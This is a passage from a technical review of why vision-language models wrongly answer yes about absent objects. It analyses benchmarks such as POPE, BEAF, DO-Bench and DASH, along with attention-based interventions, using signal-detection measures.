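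The most visible difference is that Chan and colleagues added "Answer only 'yes' or 'no'" to each question, while Yin and colleagues mention no such instruction. The added words may well have moved the cut-off, but neither paper ran both prompts. One reason for doubt is that adding "Answer Yes if possible" raised this model's yes-rate by only one point in Yin and colleagues' tests. Random sampling of the answer can't explain the gap, since they got 39.8% with it and 39.2% without it. Differences in numerical precision or in how a script reads the answer remain possible explanations.

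A yes-rate of 50% is the wrong target on POPE, because many of its yes labels are wrong or ambiguous. By Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling, a perfect judge would have a yes-rate of about 39% on the random version if it answered no to every ambiguous question, and about 46% if it answered yes to all of them. Yin and colleagues take 39.2% as a lean towards no, and they argue that contrastive decoding scores well on POPE largely because it makes models answer yes more often. Relative to the 39–46% range, 39.2% is no clear lean, and 49.67% is a slight lean towards yes.

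### Verdict, word or position?

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes combines a verdict (affirming what the question proposes), a word ("yes" itself) and often a position (the option printed first), so a lean towards yes may be a lean towards any of these. He separated them by putting moral dilemmas to ten text models in 23 configurations.

Huang first asked the model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, printing "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. Swapping the printed order isolates the effect of position, and swapping "approve" and "oppose" isolates a preference for yes. But that preference still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming, so Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label meant what. He calls any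 remaining preference for the affirming option verdict attachment. He measured each effect on a scale from −1 to +1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, so it favoured "no" and the option printed last. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a word effect of only −0.03, so a test with reversed questions would detect no bias, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancelled its preference for affirming, or perhaps it responds differently to the two formats.

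When a verifier is asked only "Is there a fork in the image?", the order of the options can't cause a yes-bias because the prompt lists no options. The bias must then come from a preference for the word "yes" or for affirming. Adding "Answer only 'yes' or 'no'" makes option order a possible cause again. The right remedy depends on the cause. Switching to A/B labels would remove a preference for the word but not one for affirming, and with a model like GPT-5.6-Luna, the labels could introduce a bias that the yes/no form didn't have.

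Huang gave his models no images, so his figures may not apply to VLMs. But one of Chan and colleagues' examples suggests that a VLM's yes or no can differ from its judgement of the image. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 7B whether a picture of strawberries on a pizza showed a normal scene, it answered yes, then explained that the scene was "not typical".

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent open models no longer answer yes to nearly everything on POPE. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, report these yes-rates:

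| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.0% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.5% | 45.0% | 51.5% |

Since the yes-rate on POPE is the average of the TPR and the FPR, these figures limit both. Qwen3-VL-32B's TPR on the random version can't exceed 83%. If its TPR was the same on the adversarial version, which normally reuses the same yes-questions, its FPR there was at least 20%. The same reasoning gives a minimum FPR of 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Wrong and ambiguous labels could account for up to about 9 points of these rates. The newer models have a yes-rate closer to 50%, but they seem more likely to say yes to absent objects that suit the scene.

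For the leading closed models, some of the clearest figures come from another two-way judgement. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs. With "AI" as the answer to detect:

| Model | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% |
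| Llama 4 Maverick | about 18% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leaned moderately towards "real". Across all the models, the criterion ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, while for people from their twenties to their sixties it was close to zero. These results show that recent models can have very different cut-offs on the same task, and that a model can detect every fake and still reject more than a fifth of the real photographs. They don't show a preference for the word "yes", because the answers were "AI" and "real".

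The formulas for d′ and the criterion also don't work with a perfect rate like Claude Fable 5's, since z(100%) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same individual animal, uses a standard correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate. A verifier that approves all 100 images that contain a fork then gets a TPR of 99.5%, so its criterion can be calculated.

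## Why does an image that only suggests an object draw a yes?

Models say yes to an image that only suggests an object partly because they expect objects that usually appear together, a tendency called the co-occurrence prior. It shows up in captions, in answers to yes/no questions and in tests on photographs edited to remove a single object. The prior doesn't explain every wrong yes, because models also say yes to look-alikes and sometimes to objects with no obvious connection to the picture.

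### Which objects do models invent?

Li and colleagues examined the objects that four of their five models invented when describing COCO photographs. On average, the ten classes that appear most often in the dataset supplied 42% to 55% of the objects invented for an image, depending on the model. If models invented all 80 classes equally often, those ten would supply about 12.5%.

One test of co-occurrence used photographs that contain a dining table and ranked the other object classes by how often they appear with one. The ten most frequent classes accounted for 56% to 66% of the objects that models hallucinated in those photographs, and the thirty most frequent accounted for 83% to 91%.

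The two rankings probably overlap, since chairs are common both near tables and in general, so the second result may partly repeat the first. The source of the habit is also uncertain. Li and colleagues suspect the instruction data, which the models' developers mostly built from COCO, but objects that appear together in COCO also appear together in real kitchens and in ordinary text, so the habit could come from other training data. Captions are also only indirect evidence about verifiers, since a model could tend to mention forks in captions and still answer correctly when asked whether an image contains one.

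### Separating the prior from yes-bias

POPE's three versions allow a test on questions of the verifier's kind, because they share their yes-questions and differ only in the absent objects, which are random, common, or the usual companions of what the image shows. Chan and colleagues published the accuracy and yes-rate of an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B on each version. Since half the correct answers are yes, both error rates follow:

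TPR = accuracy + yes-rate − 50%

FPR = yes-rate − accuracy + 50%

In the adversarial version, for example, the true positive rate is 82.23 + 57.90 − 50, or 90.1%, and the false positive rate is 57.90 − 82.23 + 50, or 25.7%.

| Version | Accuracy | Yes-rate | TPR | FPR | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.40% | 49.67% | 90.1% | 9.3% | 2.6 | +0.02 |
| Popular | 87.97% | 52.10% | 90.1% | 14.1% | 2.4 | −0.11 |
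| Adversarial | 82.23% | 57.90% | 90.1% | 25.7% | 1.9 | −0.32 |

The versions share the same yes-questions, so the TPR can be used to check whether the cut-off moved. A stronger preference for yes would mean the model needed less evidence for every object, present or absent. If that had raised the FPR from 9.3% to 25.7% with d′ still at 2.6, the TPR would have risen to about 97.5%. It stayed at 90.1%, so a yes-bias that is the same for every question can't explain the difference between the versions.

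As with InstructBLIP, the curve for absent objects moved closer to the curve for present ones, here by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A stricter cut-off that brought the adversarial FPR back down to 9.3% would therefore also reject many objects that are present, lowering the TPR to about 73%.

Some of the rise comes from bad labels. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.5% of the questions labeled "no" in the adversarial version had a wrong or ambiguous label, against 1.6% in the random version. Even if LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to all of these, they would add at most 9.5 points to its FPR, leaving about 7 points of the 16-point rise unexplained. Bad labels matter more when a system makes few errors. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method that decides where in an image a model should look. Of the answers given after a single view, 234 were wrong by POPE's labels, but 137 of those were right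 by the corrected labels.

The comparison also can't completely isolate the effect of co-occurrence. In the popular version, being common seems to raise an object's FPR by about 5 points by itself, and objects that usually appear together are often common too. Some may also resemble something in the picture.

### Removing the object and keeping the scene

A cleaner test is to ask about the same object in the same scene before and after removing it. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) did this in *BEAF* with 500 COCO photographs. A program masked every instance of an object and filled the gap with plausible background. People then discarded or retouched the faulty edits, because even a leftover shadow or the end of a cat's tail could reveal what had been removed. This produced 1,727 edited images, each paired with its original and a question such as "Is there an apple in this image?"

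The yes-rates before and after removal serve as a TPR and an FPR for the removed objects, so we can calculate d′ from them:

| Model | Yes before removal | Yes after removal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra 7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 1.5 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 1.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 1.2 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 0.7 |

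LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly switched from yes to no for only a third of the removed objects. The accuracy and recall that Moon and colleagues report for the whole dataset imply a false positive rate of about 25% over all absent objects, compared with 61% for the removed ones, so a general bias toward yes was not the main reason. A removed object always fits its scene because it was in the original image.

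Shikra did best, and Moon and colleagues suggest that its training on the locations of objects helped. But the d′ column shows that Shikra was only slightly better than LLaVA-1.5 7B at telling the two kinds of image apart. Much of its lower FPR came from a stricter cut-off, which also lowered its TPR by ten points.

BEAF also includes questions about objects that the editing left unchanged, and 5% to 7% of those answers changed. In one photograph, Shikra was wrong about several objects, but most of its answers became correct once a vase or a book was removed. That looks like an effect of the prior, with one object making the model more likely to say yes to others that are absent. But such changes were rare, so a false yes may usually depend on the whole scene rather than on a single other object. Some of the changes could also be side effects of the editing.

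The scenes in such tests usually make sense without the missing object. As Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *MissingBench-Verified*, BEAF includes a ski slope without people, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a tennis match without the ball. Guo and colleagues instead removed essential parts of objects, such as an aeroplane's engines, from 118 photographs. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. For the original photographs, every model reported the part as visible at least 93% of the time.

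After the removal, the share of correct answers ranged from 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 58%. None of the options was "yes", so a preference for that word can't explain the errors, although a preference for affirming still could. The ranking depends heavily on what counts as an approval. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong, it mostly chose "hard to see". It called a missing part clearly visible in only 16% of cases, the lowest share of the ten models, compared with 52% for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

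The expectation persisted even when the models were given evidence that the part was missing. Guo and colleagues gave them a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. Most models improved, but the best result was only 82%. In another trial, a model cropped the image around an aeroplane's tail. The crop plainly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model's answer was that the crop had cut it off. The percentages are rough because there were only 118 images, which were hand-picked and unusually difficult.

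### Varying the expectation and the evidence

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the prior and the visual evidence separately. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object, and then erased an expected object from each. A good verifier should answer yes when asked about the out-of-place object and no when asked about the erased one.

DO-Bench varies the evidence by showing the odd object in the full scene, then in a crop with its neighbours, and then almost alone. To vary what it calls the contextual prior, it leaves the image unchanged and adds a sentence before the question. For the odd object, the sentence begins "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" and denies that the object is there. This measures how far the questioner's claim sways a model's answer, not the effect of the co-occurrence prior. The questions about erased objects with no added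 sentence show the scene's own influence most directly.

The published totals don't isolate those questions, but they give the FPR for erased objects across all four wordings, which is 93% for InstructBLIP 7B, 62% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 15% for InternVL2.5-8B and 2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to only 37.5% of the questions about odd objects that were present. It therefore answered yes more often for expected objects that were absent than for unexpected ones that were present, and a fixed preference for yes could not produce that difference. The scenes and the misleading sentences both contributed to it, but the totals don't separate their effects.

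Wang and colleagues then combined the two manipulations for four sizes of InternVL2.5. Stronger denials led to more misses at every level of cropping, and closer crops led to fewer at every level of denial. The curves were roughly parallel, except where one model was already missing almost everything, which fits the additive model of the answer. However, cropping enlarges the odd object and also removes the surroundings that made it look out of place, so it changes more than the evidence.

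Traces of editing could have misled the models in any of these tests. For DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues scored each edited image for visible traces and found no significant correlation between the scores and false approvals in any of the ten models they checked. The scores cover low-level flaws such as mismatched lighting, so subtler flaws could still have misled the models.

### Look-alikes

A model can also wrongly say yes because the object asked about resembles something in the picture, even if it rarely appears alongside anything there. For *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to find an object in each of 258 COCO photographs and name something absent that could be mistaken for it, such as a magazine in a picture with a newspaper. They tested ten models, five of them also in a reasoning mode. On average, the models confirmed the real object 97.4% of the time but rejected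 the look-alike only 77.8%. The worst, Gemma-3-4B, accepted 37% of the look-alikes.

This alone doesn't show that resemblance is the cause, since there was no matching yes/no question about an ordinary absent object. That comparison was made only for questions that assume the object is present, such as whether the magazine is on the left. Models rejected the premise 72.8% of the time when the object was a random absent one and 43.5% when it was a look-alike. The images and question templates were the same, so the 29-point difference is good evidence that resemblance has an effect.

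In the additive model, a look-alike raises v, the visual evidence, while a knife and plate raise c. A generated image with a blurry metal object beside the plate may raise both, making a yes more likely.

### Searching the web for false approvals

All of these tests start with objects and scenes that somebody chose, whereas *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for pictures that make a model report an absent object. It covered 380 objects and three models: Google's small open model PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one using the language model Vicuna and the other Mistral. The question was "Can you see a fork in this image?", with the object's name changed each time.

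The search has several steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object, without mentioning it or its parts. For a hummingbird, one might be a bird feeder in a garden.
2. One variant of the method, DASH-LLM, uses these descriptions directly as search queries. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each into a generated image and adjusts that image to fool the model under test.
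3. For each query, the program retrieves the 20 closest real images. It keeps those to which the VLM says yes while an object detector gives the object a confidence below 0.1.
4. For each image it keeps, the program retrieves 50 similar ones, discards near-duplicates, and applies the same two tests again. This shows whether the error is a one-off or affects a whole type of picture.
5. It groups the surviving images into clusters of similar pictures.

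In the second step, DASH-OPT changes the inputs of the image generator to minimise

−log p(yes) − log(1 − p_det)

where p(yes) is the VLM's probability of "Yes" and p_det is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The first term rewards images that draw a yes. The second penalises the easy solution, which is to draw the object. For "gar", a kind of fish, 25 rounds of adjustment raised PaliGemma's probability of yes from 0.03 to 0.68, while the detector's confidence stayed at zero. These generated images serve only as queries, and the final collection consists of images from the web.

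The search found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. DASH-OPT found more images than DASH-LLM for every model. For PaliGemma, DASH-OPT found 222,000 images and DASH-LLM found 99,000.

An automatic search depends on its detector, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each of the 380 objects by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. When they checked PaliGemma's 137 false positives on POPE the same way, 25.5% contained the object and 22.6% were ambiguous. The automatic labels were therefore more accurate than POPE's, at least where the model's answer was yes.

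### Associations that co-occurrence doesn't explain

A co-occurrence prior would predict many of the clusters. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of water cannons, including police ones, and fireboats usually carry water cannons. It reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides.

Other associations seem to come from words. LLaVA-NeXT reported a beehive in portraits of women, perhaps because "beehive" is also a hairstyle. Several mountains have "Ptarmigan" in their names, which might have linked the word to mountain scenery. However, Augustin and colleagues checked several of the pictures, and the mountains in them had unrelated names. Colour or shape may explain a few more associations, such as blue furniture with the bluehead (a fish) and stacked oranges with a hockey puck.

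Some clusters are harder to explain. PaliGemma reported a leopard in pictures of beads. Augustin and colleagues could only guess that this was because beads with a leopard pattern exist, though none were in the cluster. The model also reported sausages in pictures of baobab trees and apples in pictures of colourful wellington boots. DASH-OPT found most of these stranger cases because its adjustments moved the queries away from the language model's suggestions. A list of objects that plausibly appear together, like the one behind POPE's adversarial questions, would miss them.

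Hallucinations of rare objects were easier to trigger than those of common ones. This seems to conflict with the caption results, in which models mostly invented common objects. But a model writing a caption is unlikely to mention a ptarmigan, whereas a yes/no question can be about one. The model may have learned to recognize the bird mainly by its surroundings, so they can determine its answer. A verifier gets this kind of question whenever a prompt asks for something unusual.

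### Do the same images fool other models?

Images found with one model often drew a false yes from other models too, but the rate varied widely. It averaged 60% for one Prismatic model, 31% for the Llama version of LLaVA-NeXT, 18% to 19% for two sizes of Qwen2-VL, and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL did hardly better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The language model matters even when the vision encoder and training procedure stay the same. Of the images that DASH-LLM had found for PaliGemma, 49% fooled LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna, 31% with Mistral and 26% with Llama. The encoder matters too, since replacing the Prismatic model's CLIP encoder with SigLIP reduced the average rate at which it was fooled from 60% to 43%. In both comparisons, the models that were fooled more often also said yes more often when the object was present, so part of the difference is a looser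 cut-off for saying yes. A looser cut-off can't explain all the differences between models in general, because Qwen2-VL recognised 85% of present objects, nearly as many as the Vicuna model's 87%, but was fooled about a third as often.

To make a lasting test, Augustin and colleagues selected images that fooled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each. The resulting benchmark, DASH-B, has 1,341 such images for 70 objects and a similar number of images that do contain the object. Four models that had no part in building it correctly rejected between 40.9% and 76.7% of the images without the object:

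| Model | FPR on POPE | FPR on DASH-B | TPR on DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.7% | 59.1% | 96.8% |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1% | 55.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2% | 39.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3% | 23.3% | 95.7% |

(GPT-4o-mini's POPE figure covers only the 77.5% of questions to which it gave a valid reply.)

A low FPR on POPE is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles suggestive images from outside COCO. In Neuhaus and Hein's tests, InternVL2.5-78B had an FPR of only 4.3% on POPE but answered yes to about half of DASH-B's images without the object. The DASH-B rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because each of those images had already fooled two good models. They are closer to the rates a verifier might have if something were selecting images for their ability to draw a yes.

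### Training on the images that DASH found

PaliGemma's developers had already trained it to answer questions about whether objects are present, but this seems to have reduced false yeses only for questions worded much like those in training. Augustin and colleagues retested it on its DASH images with 11 wordings. It answered yes for only about 31% of the images when asked "Is fork in the image?", the form closest to its training, and for more than 85% when asked "Does this image have a fork?"

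They then fine-tuned PaliGemma on their own collection, using 200 images without the object and 400 with it for each object. None of the DASH-B images were in the training set. The model's FPR on DASH-B fell from 73.6% to 54.1%, and its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the original model's accuracy as 62.0%, with the same FPR but a TPR of 97.7% instead of 86.4%. If the higher TPR is right, fine-tuning lowered the TPR to 90.0% and raised accuracy by only 6 points.

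The choice of positive examples made a large difference. In an earlier run, Augustin and colleagues used web images in which the object was prominent. After training, the model rejected 77.7% of the images in clusters it had not trained on, all of which had previously fooled it. But its TPR on Objects365, a dataset in which objects are often small, fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. When they replaced some of the positives with Objects365's own training images, the TPR there rose to 73.0%, but the model rejected only 57.6% of the images in the unseen clusters. After this second run, accuracy on POPE and on general questions about images fell by about one point, and caption scores fell slightly.

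## What happens inside the model when it defaults to yes?

Researchers have traced the default yes to training data with too few questions whose answer is no, too little attention to the image, and too much attention to tokens that carry no content. Experiments show that changing the training data or the attention can change how readily a model says yes. It is less clear that changing the attention helps a model tell present objects from absent ones, and most of the attention experiments used one family of older models.

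### Too few noes in the training data

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that VLMs learn to say yes from training data that, like the early question datasets, contains more yes answers than no answers. Language models write much of this data from captions and object labels, which describe what an image contains and provide little basis for questions about what it lacks.

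Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SVIT*, tested the idea by varying the ratio of yes to no answers in the training data. In their questions, which GPT-4 wrote from human annotations, yes was the answer 20 times as often as no. After training on 80,000 of these examples, an early LLaVA model answered yes to 1,393 of MME's questions and no to 981, although the correct answers are evenly split. When the team removed enough yes-questions to bring the ratio down to eight to one, the model gave the two answers about equally often. At one to one, it was very likely to answer no whatever the question.

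The ratio clearly matters, but the model did not simply copy it. If the ratio had passed directly into b, the fixed preference in the additive model, eight to one (log-odds of 2.1) should still have produced a strong lean towards yes. Dropping yes-questions also gave the model much less practice with yes/no questions overall, which complicates the result. By the published figures, their share of the training data would fall from 7.5% to under 1% at a ratio of one to one. MME may also be an unusual test, since LLaVA-1.5 leans towards no there and towards yes almost everywhere else.

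A shortage of training images that show broken illusions could have a similar effect. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes VLMs that answer as if an optical illusion still holds after someone has edited the picture to break it. The paper suggests that nearly all the illusions in the training data are genuine. This hypothesis would apply even if the training questions had equal numbers of yes and no answers. The models also made the same mistake in multiple-choice questions, so a preference for the word "yes" can't be the whole explanation.

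### Too little attention to the image

A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Each layer has many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the ones before it, then passes on the weighted average of their information. If the image tokens get little weight, the answer may depend mostly on what the language model would predict from the text alone.

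Evidence from captions fits this explanation. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) sorted the object words in 500 of LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions by how strongly the model attended to the image when it generated each word. About 28% of the words generated with the least attention to the image named objects that weren't there, compared with 9% to 12% of those generated with more attention.

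Yes/no answers show the opposite pattern. Jayakumar and Thilak measured the share of the last token's attention that went to the image in layers 14 to 20 of the same model on POPE's adversarial questions. It averaged 7.4% for right answers and 8.0% for wrong ones. Among yes answers, it averaged 7.8% for correct ones and 8.3% for false ones. They suggest that the model attends to the image more when it is uncertain. They also found that the scores for yes and no were closer for false yeses, differing by 0.7 on average, than for correct yeses, where they differed by 2.1, which fits this explanation.

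Changing how much attention the image gets tests the effect of attention more directly than a correlation does. When *CAST* raised the image's share from 31.4% to 43.4%, average accuracy on POPE rose from 81.4% to 87.5%. However, the published accuracy and F1 imply that on the adversarial version the TPR rose from about 73% to 85% while the FPR rose from 15% to 17%. The extra attention helped the model find objects that were there, but it did not reduce false approvals. Among the five steered settings in the same comparison, accuracy was lower the more attention the image received, though the settings also differed in other ways.

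A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B often miscounted in pictures such as those of three-legged animals, even though it attended to the relevant details.

### Moving attention away from the system tokens

Chan and colleagues proposed instead that the system text leaves too little attention for both the image and the question. LLaVA-1.5 always receives the system text first, then the image, then the question. The system text consists of a start marker and a standing instruction to the model. It contains attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention despite carrying almost no meaning. Earlier studies found that system tokens often receive over 70% of all attention.

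To test this, they changed the attention weights in LLaVA-1.5 7B while it was answering, without retraining it:

1. They selected layers 25 to 32, the last quarter of the language model.
2. For each part of the input, they added up the attention A_i on its tokens to get a total, α.
3. They set the system total to zero.
4. They shared the removed attention between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had.

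For the image, the last step gives:

α′_image = α_image + α_system × α_image / (α_image + α_question)

The formula for the question is the same, with the image and question terms swapped. Suppose the system text has 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%. Afterwards, the image has about 67% and the question 33%. Both shares have grown by the same factor, so the image still gets twice as much attention as the question.

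The table shows results on six tests of paired items. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right. The d′ values are calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates.

| Test | Correct share of yes | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Paired accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 9.8% → 19.1% | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 7.4% → 19.5% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
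| NaturalBench (yes/no part) | 50.0% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 15.2% → 25.9% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| BEAF | 34.1% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 78.6% → 84.7% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 30.8% → 21.5% | 1.7 → 1.6 |

Removing the system attention without reassigning it did little. The yes-rate on HallusionBench stayed at 89.3%, and paired accuracy on Winoground reached only 8.1%. Two methods that boost attention to the image were no better, with yes-rates of about 95% on Winoground. The same redistribution hurt results when applied in the first half of the layers and gave no consistent gain in the third quarter.

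Chan and colleagues also tried giving all the system attention to either the question or the image. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose to 58.0% when the question received it and to 51.5% when the image did. Moving attention from the question to the image yielded only 47.2%. These results are evidence against the idea that only the image receives too little attention. However, the 58.0% is barely above the 57.8% that a model would score by always answering no.

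Attention to the question probably helps a model judge an image because, by the late layers, the question tokens already contain the relevant visual information. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention between parts of the input in LLaVA models and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in the earliest layers cut that probability by about 60% on average. Stopping the final token from attending directly to the image made almost no difference on most tasks. They studied only questions that the models got right, and most of those did not call for yes or no.

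### Better perception or a stricter cut-off?

The intervention lowered the yes-rate on every test, but d′ hardly changed and may have fallen on Winoground. The model mostly became less willing to say yes, without getting better at telling when yes was the right answer.

Paired accuracy can more than double without any gain in d′, which measures how well the model separates right items from wrong ones. A model can score the right item in a pair higher than the wrong one and still answer yes to both, as happens on NaturalBench. A stricter cut-off for answering yes may fall between the two scores, and the model then gets the pair right.

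A stricter cut-off would also explain the tests on which the intervention did harm. LLaVA-1.5 already said yes too rarely on MME, so making it stricter cost accuracy. The three versions of POPE show the trade-off more clearly:

| Version | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 9.3% → 3.3% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 14.1% → 5.1% | 2.4 → 2.5 |
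| Adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 90.1% → 80.6% | 25.7% → 10.4% | 1.9 → 2.1 |

The intervention lowered the model's TPR by between nine and ten points in every version. Accuracy rose only in the adversarial version, where the intervention removed more false yeses than correct ones. The stricter cut-off explains only part of that improvement. If d′ had stayed the same, a cut-off strict enough to produce the new TPR would have left the adversarial FPR at about 14%, but it fell to 10.4%.

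### Coarse summaries and a default yes

Chan and colleagues explain the results differently. They propose that the model answers from an overall impression and otherwise falls back on yes. Attention sinks, they argue, encourage the model to blend image and text into a coarse summary, which lacks detail because the model gives too little attention to the image and question. This would explain why redistributing attention improves results on tests that depend on details but worsens them on MME and POPE's random version.

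This fits the direction of the results, but so does a stricter cut-off for answering yes, and two of their other findings fit the cut-off better. On NaturalBench, redistribution raised paired accuracy by 13 points on the yes/no questions but by only 2 points, from 39.5% to 41.5%, on the A/B ones. Better access to visual detail should have helped with both. And for the picture of strawberries on a pizza, redistribution changed the model's answer from yes to no, but the model described the topping as unusual in its explanation both with and without redistribution.

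To test for blending more directly, the researchers measured how similar the image and text vectors were in the late layers. Redistribution lowered the similarity from 0.137 to 0.090 on Winoground and from 0.136 to 0.090 on MME. The similarity fell as predicted, but by almost the same amount on the benchmark where accuracy rose as on the one where accuracy dropped.

The role they give to attention sinks is also hard to reconcile with one of the papers they cite for it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. When they removed the start marker from the input to Gemma 7B, a text-only model, the effect of a small change to one word spread further through the other tokens. In one head they examined, the start marker also contributed the smallest vector, so attending to it did almost nothing.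 If LLaVA-1.5 works the same way, removing attention to the sink should have little effect, as Chan and colleagues found, but reassigning that attention should make the signals from the image and question much stronger.

Some independent evidence supports the idea of a fallback yes. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) printed POPE questions on a white strip below the image and told the models only to answer the questions in the image. The yes-rate rose from 62% to 99% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 53% to 99% for InstructBLIP, while a blank strip changed almost nothing. They attribute the increase to the image encoder concentrating on the printed words. Qwen2.5-VL, given the same instruction, answered yes 43% of the time and was slightly more accurate than usual. So some models default to yes when they can't process the input properly. But Lan and colleagues found little preference for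 either answer when they removed the whole image, so missing information does not always lead to a yes.

### Do the results hold for other models?

Chan and colleagues studied only one-word answers, mostly in the LLaVA family, and results varied even there. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has better training data and processes images at higher resolution, responded to the intervention much like LLaVA-1.5 7B on most tests, but its accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%. A score that far below chance suggests the intervention disrupted the model as well as making it stricter. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, redistribution raised the yes-rate on Winoground from 74.4% to 79.3%.

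In Qwen2-VL-7B, it changed accuracy by less than half a point on all six tests. The largest gain was on HallusionBench, from 69.1% to 69.4%, or two or three questions. Moving attention from the question to the image did more harm, lowering accuracy on SugarCrepe from 77.1% to 72.7%. They take this as support for their view over the image-centred one. But a method that does slightly less damage than another is weak evidence about the cause of yes-bias, and they did not report Qwen2-VL's yes-rates. They suggest that Qwen2-VL may allocate attention more efficiently because its developers trained the image encoder and language model together.

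### Other signals inside the model

Total attention on the image may be too crude a measure. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) recorded how each head divides its attention among four sources and trained a simple classifier on this to detect hallucinations on POPE. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the classifier scored about 0.98 on yes answers and on no answers separately, while one given only the answer scored 0.50. The pattern across heads therefore helps identify errors in a way that the answer alone does not, though this doesn't show that the pattern causes them.

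The image vectors may also lose information. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, argue that as these vectors pass through the language model, they lose their connection to the patches they came from. Ordinary training rewards predicting the right next word and only weakly constrains the image vectors. They added a training objective that rewards vectors from patches showing a cat, for example, for predicting the word "cat" and penalizes other vectors for predicting it. This improved hallucination scores for both LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the vectors have lost information about their patches, giving them more attention would not restore it.

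Other errors seem to involve particular concepts, which would make them part of the co-occurrence prior. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) attributes one invented object to overactive neurons related to utensils, much as a knife and plate might suggest a fork. This is a single illustrated case, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

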